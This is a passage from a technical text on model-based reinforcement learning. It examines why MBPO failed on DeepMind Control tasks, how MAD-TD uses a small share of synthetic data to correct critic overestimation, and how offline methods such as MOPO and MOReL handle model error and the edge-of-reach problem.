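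These errors occurred on the replay buffer, which is the model's own training data, so the model was failing even before the policy reached states outside that data. Compounding error can't explain this, because every rollout was one step long.

The combined percentage can also hide a serious failure to predict rewards, and this possibility turned out to be important. Suppose the state part of the target has a length of 10 and the reward is 1. A model that predicts the state perfectly but always predicts a reward of zero has an error of only about 10%, although an agent could learn nothing about the task from its predictions.

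Unlike SAC's critic, MBPO's critic either assigned extremely low values or predicted no return. On the two tasks with four-legged agents, however, synthetic data made overestimation worse.

Replacing the learned model with a perfect one made the critic's extreme underestimation almost disappear. This is better evidence of underestimation than low critic values alone, because a policy that never improves earns very little reward. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suggested that synthetic and real transitions were giving the critic conflicting targets, so its values never settled. They tried layer normalisation, which often keeps critics from producing extreme values, but it didn't help.

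### A perfect model was not enough

For the perfect-model test, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil changed the DMC simulator so it could start from any state in the replay buffer. MBPO used this simulator to generate its one-step rollouts, with all other settings unchanged. In effect, the agent received 400 extra real transitions for every step it took.

They tried this on six tasks, some of which MBPO had previously learned and some it hadn't. The agent now improved on tasks where it had previously failed completely, so the learned model's errors were a major cause of those failures. But it still wasn't consistently more data-efficient than SAC on three of the six tasks, and it remained worse than SAC on the hopper.

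This is surprising, because a perfect model has no errors to exploit and can't make the agent pessimistic. One possible explanation is that one-step rollouts from the buffer mostly show new actions in states the agent has already visited, so they contain little about parts of the task it hasn't reached. For example, an agent that can't stand up would receive many accurate examples of what happens on the ground.

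Gu and colleagues found that true dynamics always helped on their reaching task, but they used ten-step rollouts, a simpler robot and a different learning method. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also investigated loss of plasticity, a side effect of making many updates per step. Networks that train for a long time on constantly changing targets can lose the ability to learn something new. The usual remedy is to reset the networks to random weights periodically but keep the replay buffer, so they can learn again from all the data collected so far.

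Resetting the world model every 20,000 steps made no difference. Resetting the policy and critic at the same interval let MBPO learn both four-legged tasks, where it beat ordinary SAC by a wide margin. MBPO also made some progress on humanoid-walk but none on the remaining three tasks. With the same resets, SAC beat MBPO on most of the tasks. Loss of plasticity was therefore part of the problem, but synthetic data still put MBPO at a disadvantage.

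The two agents may also have differed in how often they trained. The table of settings lists 20 updates per step for both, but one passage describes SAC as making only one per step. If the passage is right, the extra updates, rather than the synthetic data, could account for some of the difference in critic values and plasticity. They wouldn't explain the results of the sweep, which varied only the share of synthetic data.

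Finally, they tried to fix the problem by tuning the model's hyperparameters. In 441 training runs at S = 0.95, they varied the size and learning rate of the model's networks, how often the networks were refitted, and how many synthetic transitions the model produced. No combination worked consistently. On hopper-stand, the best run briefly reached a return of 93 and then collapsed, while SAC averaged 300 after the same 50,000 steps.

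Barkley and Fridovich-Keil were too pessimistic in concluding that the difference between Gym and DMC was fundamental and that modern techniques couldn't remove it. They had tuned many settings of the model's networks, but had not varied the form of the targets those networks were trained to predict.

### Two faults in the model's targets

In the follow-up, the two researchers traced most of the failures to those targets. MBPO's networks predict the state and the reward together, with a single training objective for both. If the numbers describing the state are much larger than the reward, the objective can improve a great deal while the reward prediction stays useless.

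With squared error, for example, being off by 1 on a speed of 10 adds 1 to the loss. Predicting zero when the true reward is 0.1 adds only 0.01, even though the prediction misses the entire reward, so training mainly reduces the speed error. MBPO uses a likelihood objective instead, but the researchers found that it had the same imbalance. The model's predicted rewards shrank toward zero, and the critic then learned to assign low value to almost everything the agent did.

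As a simplified example, suppose the agent actually earns a reward of 1 at every step, so the true value is 100 with γ = 0.99. If the model predicts the next states correctly but always predicts zero reward, and real and synthetic transitions cover the same situations, the critic learns from an average reward of 1 − S, where S is the synthetic share of its training data. Its estimate is 95 at S = 0.05, 50 at S = 0.5 and 5 at S = 0.95.

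The model's reward errors can change which action looks best, because real and synthetic transitions cover different situations. The real ones mostly record what older policies did, while the synthetic ones contain the current policy's actions. Suppose an old action earned 0.2 and a new one would earn 0.4, but the model predicts zero for the new one. The critic may then prefer the old action. If every value shrank by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same, though the differences would be harder to distinguish from noise.

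This could help explain why a small synthetic share was enough to stop progress on humanoid-stand. When a new action has appeared only in synthetic transitions, the critic has no real reward for it, whatever the value of S. The agent also tries its new actions in the environment, but it generates 400 synthetic transitions for each real one. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

The other fault was residual prediction, meaning that the model predicted the change in the state rather than the next state. On humanoid-stand, this inflated the variance of the model's predictions and made its synthetic transitions unreliable. Residual prediction is usually sensible, because if a robot's position barely changes between steps, a model that predicts no change is already nearly right.

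The two forms contain the same information, because the model takes the current state as input and can add the predicted change to it. But one can be harder to learn. If a quantity has a variance of 1 at each step and a correlation of 0.95 between steps, the variance of its change is only 0.1. If the correlation is 0.2, the variance of the change is 1.6, larger than that of the quantity itself. Sudden contacts and longer time steps both weaken the correlation, and DMC's time steps are longer than Gym's. This might be why residual prediction caused more trouble on DMC, although the benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

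The repair has two parts. First, the program rescales the rewards and next states separately before training, using the mean and standard deviation of each in the replay buffer, and converts the predictions back afterwards. Second, the networks predict the next state directly. The two researchers tested each part separately on all seven failing tasks.

| Model's targets | Result on the seven tasks |
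|---|---|
| Change in state, not rescaled (original MBPO) | Close to a random policy |
| Change in state, rescaled | Rewards no longer collapsed, but returns stayed low |
| Next state, not rescaled | Close to a random policy |
| Next state, rescaled | Strong and stable learning on five tasks |

With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on the three humanoid tasks and the two four-legged ones, and still performed well on all six Gym tasks. Doubling the width of the model's hidden layers improved the humanoid results further. The synthetic share remained at 0.95.

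Returns fell in the sweep as S rose because the original model produced bad data, and a larger share exposed the agent to more of it. After the repair, the same high share helped on most of these tasks.

The repair is harder to reconcile with the perfect-model test. A repaired model can't be more accurate than the simulator, yet MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks with the repaired model and did not beat it consistently with the simulator. The choice of tasks may explain part of this, because the hopper was a problem in both experiments. The repair also doesn't explain why ALM failed, since ALM uses a different kind of model and both researchers based their diagnosis on MBPO.

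### Why filtering uncertain data failed

Two later versions of MBPO try to avoid bad transitions by discarding those the model is uncertain about. The follow-up tested both on humanoid-stand with one-step rollouts, and both failed until the researchers also repaired the model.

M2AC, the filter from *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020), measures disagreement by comparing one network's prediction with the combined prediction of the others. It discards the most uncertain transitions and lowers each remaining reward from r̂ to r̂ − αu, where u is the disagreement and α scales the penalty. In the follow-up, M2AC kept half the transitions and used α = 0.001.

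M2AC's filter and penalty can't correct a model whose networks have all learned to predict rewards near zero. Because the networks agree, the filter can't tell that their predictions are wrong. Even if it rejects the worst half, the other half can have the same fault. The penalty then makes the error slightly larger. If the true reward is 0.5, the prediction is 0 and the disagreement is 10, M2AC trains the critic on a reward of −0.01.

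Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, argue that MBPO's fixed schedule of rollout lengths wrongly treats the model as equally accurate everywhere. Their method, MACURA, takes disagreement among the model's networks as a sign that the model is unreliable, and ends a rollout when that disagreement passes a threshold. It outperformed earlier Dyna-style methods on standard MuJoCo tasks. With one-step rollouts, the same rule accepts or rejects each transition, so MACURA can in principle reject them all.

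MACURA measures disagreement by comparing the bell curves that each pair of networks predicts for the next state. If two curves have the same standard deviation σ and their centres are a distance d apart, the measure equals d²/(8σ²), so tripling σ while d stays the same divides the measure by nine. If residual prediction widens every network's bell curve, MACURA may therefore become less likely to detect disagreement between the networks.

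The measure also covers only next states. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume in their analysis that the reward function is known, so it cannot be learned badly. MBPO on DMC had to learn its rewards, and a transition with an accurate next state but a reward wrongly predicted as zero would pass MACURA's test.

The threshold was also lenient. The program took the 95th percentile of disagreement among first-step predictions, averaged it over past rounds, and multiplied it by 5. If typical disagreement stays constant, at least 95% of the transitions will pass, even if the model is poor everywhere. Frauenknecht and colleagues had used the same multiplier for Gym's humanoid, and values from 0.3 to 30 across tasks. A stricter threshold might have rejected more of the harmful data, but the follow-up didn't tune either method extensively.

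With the repaired model, both methods learned humanoid-stand. The repair did not change how they filtered or penalised data, which is good evidence that the main problem was the model that generated it. With the original model, a strict filter could at best have discarded all the synthetic transitions and reduced MBPO to SAC, but it could not have supplied the missing rewards.

### Pessimism rather than exploitation

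In most of the DMC tasks where MBPO failed, its model predicted little reward for any behaviour and the critic's values were too low, so good behaviour didn't look worthwhile to the agent. In model exploitation, by contrast, the policy finds behaviour whose value the model overestimates. The two failures look superficially alike because in both the agent trains mostly in a flawed model and then does badly in the real environment.

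Restoring the missing rewards and making the state predictions more reliable fixed the problem, which supports this reading. Penalising uncertain rewards, a standard defence against exploitation, didn't help. The errors were also already in the model's predictions on its own training data, so optimisation pressure wasn't needed to find them.

Unlike the agent that undervalued a good jump, MBPO had the data to correct its pessimism. It refitted its model every 250 steps on real transitions that included the correct rewards. But the training objective gave those rewards too little weight, so collecting more transitions of the same kind might not have helped.

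The four-legged tasks are a partial exception, because the critic overestimated values there. Exploitation might have contributed, but the resets suggest much of the trouble was in the policy and critic. Each reset randomized the policy's and critic's weights but left the world model's errors in place, and MBPO still learned to walk and run. If the policy had mainly been exploiting the model, it could have found the same errors again. Neither paper compares the policies' returns inside the model with their real returns, so a smaller amount of exploitation remains possible.

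### The hopper tasks

On hopper-stand and hopper-hop, the repair stopped the predicted rewards from collapsing and reduced the variance of the predictions, but the agent's performance still stalled. The two researchers suspected that the cause was the hopper's touch sensors, which measure contact forces and whose readings jump when the foot meets the ground.

MBPO's networks predict a single bell curve for each number, which describes such a signal poorly. Suppose a sensor will read either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The bell curve with the right mean and variance is centred on 5, a reading that never occurs, and about 16% of its draws are negative. The model also draws each number independently, so it can combine a strong contact force with a foot position well above the ground. The Doom agent's mixture of bell curves could at least represent two separate outcomes for the same number.

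With the touch readings removed from the observations, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop. A model better suited to sudden contacts might therefore solve the standing task with the touch readings included, but it probably won't be enough for hopping. Even with the simulator, which predicts every contact exactly, MBPO had not matched SAC on the hopper.

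## When five per cent of model data helps: MAD-TD

MBPO failed to learn to make a simulated humanoid stand when even a small share of its training data was synthetic. But Voelcker and colleagues found that a small share made learning more stable on the same humanoid. Their method, MAD-TD (model-augmented data for temporal difference learning), replaces 5% of each training batch with one-step predictions from a world model. These predictions correct an error in the critic that arises even when an agent trains only on real data.

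### Errors on actions the agent never tried

In bootstrapping, each target includes the critic's estimate for the action that the current policy would choose in the next state. But older policies collected most of the data in the replay buffer, so the agent may never have tried that action in that state. If it hasn't, no real transition directly corrects the critic's estimate.

Suppose an older policy crouched in some state, and the critic correctly values crouching at 10. The current policy would leap instead. Leaping is really worth 8, but the critic estimates its value at 14. When the critic trains on the step that led to this state, its target includes 0.99 × 14, or 13.9, instead of 7.9, so it overvalues the earlier action by about 6. More training on the recorded crouch won't necessarily lower the estimate for the leap.

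Such errors tend to be overestimates, because the policy learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. Voelcker and colleagues compare this to an adversarial search. The same selection effect occurs in model exploitation, where the policy finds the world model's errors instead of the critic's. Trying the leap in the real environment would correct the estimate, but with a high update ratio the policy and critic change many times between real steps.

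Voelcker and colleagues measured these errors with TD3, a model-free method, on a task in which a simulated dog learns to walk. They set aside about 5% of the real transitions as validation data. Periodically, they reset the simulator to the states in this data, let the current policy choose an action, and recorded the true outcome. The critic's error was larger on the validation data than on its training data, and larger still on the current policy's actions, which an ordinary validation test would have missed. When they raised the update ratio from 1 to 8 and then 16, the critic overestimated more.

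The agent already had standard protections, including a second critic, so that each target used the lower of two estimates. These kept the values from growing without limit but didn't make them accurate, and severe early overestimates took a long time to fade. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, by several of the same researchers, had already identified overestimation as a fundamental problem at such ratios. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) attributes persistent overestimation in existing model-based agents to a mismatch between policies.

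A simplified analysis shows how this mismatch can destabilise training. Suppose the critic's estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the buffer contains data from several old policies Π_i. The matrix D_i records how often policy i visited each state and took each action, P contains the transition probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. Training the critic for the current policy Π is stable if the matrix on the left is positive definite, a condition under which the updates pull the weights toward a fixed solution:

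Σ D_i(I − γPΠ) = Σ D_i(I − γPΠ_i) + γ Σ D_iP(Π_i − Π).

The first sum on the right is always positive definite. The second is zero if the current policy matches the old ones, but otherwise it can make training unstable. Good features can still keep training stable when the condition fails. The features of a deep network also change during training, so the formula can't be used to predict when a particular agent will fail.

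### One-step predictions for the missing actions

MAD-TD gives the critic training examples for the current policy's actions. For 5% of the transitions in each batch, it keeps the recorded state but replaces the recorded action with the one the current policy would take, then uses the world model to predict the reward and next state. In the example, a prediction for the leap might give a target of 8.5. This is slightly too high, but training on it moves the critic's estimate of 14 much closer to the real value of 8.

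A batch of 512 contains about 26 synthetic transitions. At MAD-TD's default update ratio of 8, the critic trains on about 205 of them per real step, compared with about 4,860 for MBPO at a synthetic share of 0.95. (The paper's table of settings gives a "model data proportion" of 0.95, which contradicts its text and is probably the share of real data.)

The world model is a simplified version of the one in TD-MPC2, an earlier model-based agent. An encoder compresses each observation into 512 numbers, and the model predicts the next compressed state and the reward. Training penalises errors in both predictions, as well as any difference between the critic's values for the predicted and real next states. This extra penalty partly remedies objective mismatch, since it focuses the model on errors that change the critic's value estimates.

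Voelcker and colleagues expect the model to handle untried actions better than the critic does, because training steers the policy towards actions the critic overrates, while the model learns to fit recorded outcomes. This is only partly true once the critic trains on the model's predictions. If the model overrates the leap, the critic will learn to overrate it too, and the policy will then favour it. Voelcker and colleagues keep the synthetic share small to limit the damage from such errors.

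### Results on the dog and the humanoid

The main experiments used the dog and humanoid tasks, the hardest in the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten training runs per task. As the update ratio rose, returns on the dog tasks stagnated or fell without synthetic data, but rose or stayed about the same with 5% synthetic data. The humanoid results were similar. The synthetic data also removed the critic's early overestimation on all these tasks. In a repeat of the dog-walking test, adding synthetic data closed the gap between the critic's error on validation data and its error on the current policy's actions.

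Both versions of the agent trained a world model, because the encoder that supplies the critic's inputs is trained with the model. The improvement therefore came from the synthetic transitions, not from better inputs. MAD-TD made a high update ratio safe, but the extra updates brought only limited gains, except on the task where the dog had to run.

Voelcker and colleagues then replaced the policy's actions in the synthetic data with random ones. Returns on both the dog and the humanoid fell close to the level without any synthetic data. Random actions are also mostly untried, so training the critic on untried actions wasn't enough. It needed training on the actions used in its own targets.

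They found a similar problem with SynthER, which trains a generative model on the replay buffer and adds its output to the training data. Among the dog and humanoid tasks, SynthER beat a random policy only on the humanoid stand and walk tasks. Its critic's values quickly diverged on the tasks where it failed. SynthER differs from MAD-TD in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the random-action test.

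The quality of the model also mattered. Its hidden layers normally had 512 units, and returns fell each time Voelcker and colleagues made them smaller. A model with 64 units still helped somewhat, but much smaller ones made the agent perform worse than it did without synthetic data. Bad predictions can apparently do harm even when only 5% of the data is synthetic. But shrinking the model may also have given the critic worse inputs, because the encoder and the model train together.

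Voelcker and colleagues also compared MAD-TD with BRO, a method that allows high update ratios by periodically resetting its networks. BRO was unreliable without resets, while MAD-TD hardly benefited from them. With resets, BRO's final returns were close to MAD-TD's, but its average return over all of training fell further short of the best. Resets could also be dangerous on a physical robot because it would have to act with an untrained policy again.

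These results suggest that wrong critic values cause many of the failures that researchers had blamed on loss of plasticity. They don't rule out plasticity loss, especially in other environments. MAD-TD also plans with its world model to improve each action just before the agent takes it. When Voelcker and colleagues turned this planning off, resets still helped on some tasks in a wider set.

### How much synthetic data is too much?

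Voelcker and colleagues tried larger synthetic shares at an update ratio of 8. Shares well above 5% brought no statistically significant improvement, and high shares reduced returns. They conclude that the agent had learned to exploit the model. This is plausible, but for this test they reported only returns in the real environment. A consistent bias in the model's predictions could also lower returns as the share rises, even if the agent had not learned to exploit it, as happened with MBPO.

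A toy calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows how the best share depends on the size of the model's error. Suppose we have two estimates of an action's value. The estimate from real data is correct on average but has variance v. The model's estimate has no random error but is always off by a bias b. If we average them, giving the model's estimate a weight of S, the expected squared error is

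(1 − S)²v + S²b².

This is lowest at S = v/(v + b²). The table gives the error for v = 1 and three sizes of bias.

| Synthetic share, S | Error if b = 0.25 | Error if b = 1 | Error if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 4.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 14.4 |
| Best share | 94% | 50% | 6% |

With the large bias, any share of synthetic data above 12% is worse than using real data alone, but with the small bias, even relying entirely on the model is much better than using real data alone.

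The calculation treats the bias as fixed, but it can grow as the policy exploits the model. Suppose b starts at 0.25 and the policy then moves toward actions where it is 4. With a 95% share of model data, the error rises from 0.06 to 14.4. With a 5% share, it rises only from 0.90 to 0.94. A 95% share becomes worse than using no model data once the bias exceeds about 1.05, while a 5% share still helps up to a bias of about 6.2. A small share is therefore a sensible precaution if we don't know how far the policy will exploit the model.

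The formula also understates how much 5% can help, because it assumes that real data provides an estimate for every action. With a bias of 4, the best share reduces the error by only 6%, which seems far too little to explain MAD-TD's results. For an untried action, the model may provide the only direct training target, and the share mainly determines how often the critic trains on it. A small share could then be enough to correct the critic if the model is accurate, or to mislead it if the model is wrong.

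### Changing the share during training

Both v and b can change as the agent collects data. Suppose ten times as much real data reduces v to a tenth, while b stays at 0.25. The best synthetic share then falls from 94% to 62%, and another tenfold increase in data lowers it to 14%. But if b² shrinks as quickly as v, the best share doesn't change. The share should fall only if the model improves more slowly than the estimates from real data.

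Lai and colleagues argued for lowering the synthetic share during training. They based this argument on an upper limit on how far an agent's return could fall short of the best possible. They analysed an idealised learner in a deterministic environment with a known reward function, where each training transition is real with probability β = 1 − S. One part of the limit comes from having too few training examples, and another from the model's errors.

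With a fixed amount of real data, lowering β means adding synthetic transitions. The learner then has more examples in total, which reduces the first part of the limit. But each extra prediction is another chance for the model to make an unusually large error, and the limit has to allow for the largest one. The second part therefore grows even if the model's typical error stays the same.

According to this analysis, the best β is roughly proportional to the number of real samples. For example, if 5% real data is best after 10,000 steps, about 50% would be best after 100,000. The main weakness of this argument is the assumption that the model's typical error stays fixed, since models usually improve with more data.

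Early in training, the model is at its worst, but value estimates from a small amount of real data can be even worse. The toy calculation suggests that this is why using the most synthetic data at that stage can help, although Lai and colleagues call an earlier method's use of this schedule confusing.

Lai and colleagues' second agent, which adjusted MBPO's settings during training, learned schedules that fit this analysis. Starting with 50% real data instead of 5% made little difference to the final results. Lai and colleagues also trained this agent on each of three simulated robots and tested it on the other two. It did slightly worse on the new robots than an agent trained for them, but clearly beat MBPO's original settings. On Hopper, training the second agent took about 90 hours, five or six times as long as training MBPO once.

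*Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides similar evidence from agents that learn from fixed datasets. When only 1% to 10% of the real data was available, raising the synthetic share of the training data to 60% often brought no further benefit or reduced performance. When at least half of the real data was available, the best synthetic share was typically about a third.

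MAD-TD keeps the share of model-generated data fixed at 5%. Voelcker and colleagues expect some synthetic data to remain useful throughout training, because new policies may not return to old states. Even a growing buffer would then lack the current policy's actions in those states. If they are right, the best share might fall during training but never reach zero.

### Replay as an alternative to a model

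An agent can also get more from its data without a learned model by training repeatedly on real transitions from its replay buffer. van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, point out that replay is a limited kind of model. Given a recorded state and action, it returns the recorded outcome, just as a perfect model of a deterministic environment would. They therefore expected replay to do at least as well as a learned model that only makes predictions from recorded states.

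Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games by comparing Rainbow, a model-free agent that uses replay, with SimPLe, an agent that trained its policy only on a learned model's predictions. An earlier comparison had favoured SimPLe, but it used Rainbow settings suited to 50 million steps of play. They adjusted Rainbow for about 100,000 steps, roughly two hours of play. The agent started using replay earlier, trained on it more often, and counted rewards over 20 steps instead of 3 before relying on its own value estimates.

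Rainbow beat SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. Its median score matched SimPLe's after 70,000 steps and was about 25% higher by 100,000. It trained on 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million synthetic ones. These results show that researchers should compare model-based agents with well-tuned replay. But they don't show whether a small amount of synthetic data would have improved Rainbow, because SimPLe trained only on synthetic data.

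Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved that one-step predictions from replayed states can make a critic's values grow without limit. Their example has two states, which the critic values at w and 2w, where w is its only weight. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero. If w is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a transition from the first state to the second has a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Training on this transition increases w, while training on transitions from the second state reduces it.

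If both next states are equally likely, the weight grows without limit whenever more than 68% of the updates start from the first state, even with a perfect model. This happens because the predictions often lead to the second state, but the critic rarely trains on transitions that start there. Replaying whole real episodes avoids this imbalance because the states and transitions come from the same experience.

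But that guarantee applies to a linear critic that evaluates the mixture of policies in the buffer. The critics in TD3 and SAC evaluate the current policy, whose actions may not be in the buffer. Without synthetic data, MAD-TD is essentially a replay-based agent, and it stopped benefiting from extra updates on the dog tasks. A learned model can help by predicting the outcomes of untried actions, which replay can't provide.

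Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest two safer ways to use a model. One is to plan the agent's next action, as MAD-TD also does, because acting on a wrong prediction produces the data that corrects it. The other is to use the model to predict backwards, from a recorded state to a state and action that could have led there. A wrong prediction then mostly changes the value of an imaginary state instead of a real one. In a small maze, agents learned faster with backward predictions than with forward ones, though replay did slightly better than backward predictions late in training.

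### Why 5% helped here but not in MBPO

MAD-TD and the failed MBPO experiments used almost the same kind of synthetic transitions. In both, the model predicted one step from a recorded state, using an action from the current policy. The biggest difference was probably the quality of the predictions.

An accurate model lowers the critic's inflated estimate of an untried action's value to about the real value. MBPO's original model predicted rewards close to zero, so even a small share of synthetic data could lower the estimate so far that the agent went back to an action it had already tried.

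Two experiments support this explanation. With MAD-TD's smallest models, training on just 5% model-generated data made the agent worse. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) that repairing MBPO's model was enough to make even 95% model-generated data helpful on the humanoid.

MAD-TD's model may have avoided the same fault because its training penalizes reward errors separately from errors that change a state's value. Its compressed states also have a limited range, so large sensor readings can't dominate training in the same way. But Voelcker and colleagues didn't try MBPO's model in MAD-TD, and the two agents use different critics and learning methods. The best share of model data for the repaired MBPO is also unknown, because Barkley and Fridovich-Keil kept it at 95%.

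The agent can learn little about states far from any it has visited, even from accurate one-step predictions. On a separate set of robot-arm tasks, MAD-TD learned quickly when it received frequent rewards but more slowly when rewards were hard to find. It also did worse than BRO on some simple tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. Voelcker and colleagues suspect that its networks, which they took from an agent tuned for complex problems, were too large for these tasks.

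## Learning from a fixed dataset: penalties and the edge-of-reach problem

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded transitions and never acts in the environment during training. This suits fields such as medicine and driving, where trial and error could hurt people, but it removes the usual correction for model exploitation. In the earlier example, a couple of real failures corrected the overrated jump. An offline agent would keep its estimate of 6.7 throughout training, and no one would discover the mistake until after deployment.

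Longer training can make this worse, because it gives the optimiser more time to find the model's errors. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model to a million recorded steps and optimised a policy in it without safeguards. At its best, the policy did about as well as earlier model-free offline methods. But on three of the four simulated robots, its performance outside the learned model could drop quickly after a few hundred updates.

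### MOPO: paying for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to fixed datasets by subtracting a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates how wrong the model might be about action a in state s, and λ controls how strongly that uncertainty is penalized. Suppose the penalty is 2 for the jump, which has only three recorded tries, and zero for the well-recorded safe route. The jump's value falls from 6.7 to 4.7, so the agent takes the safe route, which is worth 5. The same penalty would also make the agent reject a jump that really was worth 6.7.

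The argument for the penalty has three steps.

1. A policy's return in the model differs from its real return only because the model predicts some next states wrongly. Each wrong prediction contributes γ times the difference between the real value of the predicted state and the real value of the state that would actually follow.
2. That difference is at most the model's error, measured by total variation distance, times the range of possible values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the range is 1/(1 − γ).
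3. If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalties remove at least as much return as the errors could have added. The penalised return is then a lower limit on the real return of every policy.

It follows that the policy with the highest penalised return has a real return of at least

η(π) − 2λε_u(π)

for every policy π. Here η(π) is the real return of π, and ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of u along its rollouts in the model. Suppose the policy that collected the data returns 50 and its penalties, λε_u, add up to 3. A better policy returns 80 with penalties of 10, and a daring one returns 95 with penalties of 40. The formula gives 44, 60 and 15, so MOPO should find a policy that returns at least 60.

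The guarantee needs an error estimate that is never too low, and no known method provides one for a neural network. Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output. If all the networks make the same mistake and all predict small standard deviations, the penalty will be too small. The estimate also includes the environment's own randomness, so the agent is penalized for actions whose outcomes are random but well modeled. The theoretical λ is also very strict. With γ = 0.99 it is 99, so an error of 0.01 would cancel almost all of the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues therefore tuned λ by hand.

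MOPO was tested on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. It scored higher than unpenalised MBPO on 11 of 12 datasets, and on six it had the best average of all the methods tested. MBPO did better only on a Hopper dataset that included expert behaviour, where MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56, and simply imitating the data scored 112.

The penalty helped most when the task required behaviour missing from the data. In one test, the dataset showed a half-cheetah running, but the new task rewarded jumping while running. The best episode in the dataset scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO averaged 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, and the results without it varied very widely between runs. On an ordinary half-cheetah dataset, removing the penalty made almost no difference to the average return (6,406 with it and 6,409 without).

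### MOReL: stopping at the border of the known

Kidambi and colleagues developed MOReL at the same time. It classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown. If the agent tries an unknown pair in the model, it goes to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. Known pairs keep their predicted next states and ordinary rewards.

In theory, a combination is known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most α. In practice, MOReL trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance is above a chosen threshold, the combination counts as unknown.

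For rewards between −R and R, the analysis sets κ = R, which makes HALT as bad as the worst possible life in the environment. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, entering it is worth about −100. If the model has the right starting states, the best policy's real return exceeds that of MOReL's policy by at most

ε_π + 4γRα/(1 − γ)² + 2R × E[γ^T]/(1 − γ).

Here ε_π is how far the planner's policy falls short of optimal in the pessimistic model, and T is the number of steps before the best policy first tries something unknown. If T is 100, the last term is 73 out of a possible range of 200, but it falls to 1.3 if T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better when the data doesn't cover what the best policy does.

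The middle term has the same weakness as the bounds for MBPO. With α = 0.01, it is 396, which is larger than the range of returns, so the guarantee is informative only if the model is far more accurate.

MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 datasets in the main experiments. On D4RL it averaged 64, compared with 37 for MOPO. During training, the policy's return in the pessimistic model stayed close to its real return. This is more direct evidence than a good final score that the policy was not exploiting the model's errors.

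MOPO's penalty allows some risks that MOReL's rule forbids. Suppose a shortcut gains 20 units of reward but includes three uncertain steps, each with a penalty of 2. MOPO's agent would still take it, because the gain exceeds the total penalty of 6. If the uncertainty of any of those steps exceeds MOReL's threshold, MOReL's agent goes to HALT at that step and never reaches the rest of the shortcut.

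Both ideas are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents them as the usual protection for an offline agent with a world model. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO, a common policy-optimisation algorithm, to train real robots. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts at doubtful points, which is equivalent to MOReL's rule with a reward of zero in HALT. But MOPO is still weak on expert data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

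### Failure with a perfect model

If model error is the main problem in offline learning, a perfect model should solve it. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and similar methods become zero.

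The table gives D4RL scores for RAVL and for MOBILE, a newer penalty method that beat MOPO on 11 of 12 datasets in the RAVL paper's comparison.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
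| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, five of MOBILE's nine scores fell below 20. Two of the half-cheetah scores hardly changed, so the paper's abstract is too strong when it says that existing methods "completely fail" in this test. But model error alone cannot explain the collapse on the other robots.

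Sims and colleagues blame the short rollouts. Like MBPO, these methods start rollouts from recorded states and stop them after k steps, often five or fewer. Sims and colleagues define edge-of-reach states as those that can be reached at step k but not earlier under any policy. The critic's training targets include the values of these states, but the critic is never trained on actions taken in them.

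### A two-step example

In a simple example, an agent in a corridor of squares numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on can stay where it is or step right, but it can't go back. Staying in square 0 earns 0.5 units and everything else earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, staying there forever is worth 5 and leaving is worth 0. The dataset contains only square 0, rollouts last two steps, and the model is perfect.

A rollout can go from square 0 to square 1 to square 2, where it stops, so the critic trains on actions taken in squares 0 and 1. Square 2 appears only as a next state, so nothing directly corrects the critic's estimate there. Suppose that estimate happens to start at 10.

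- Stepping right from square 1 has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.
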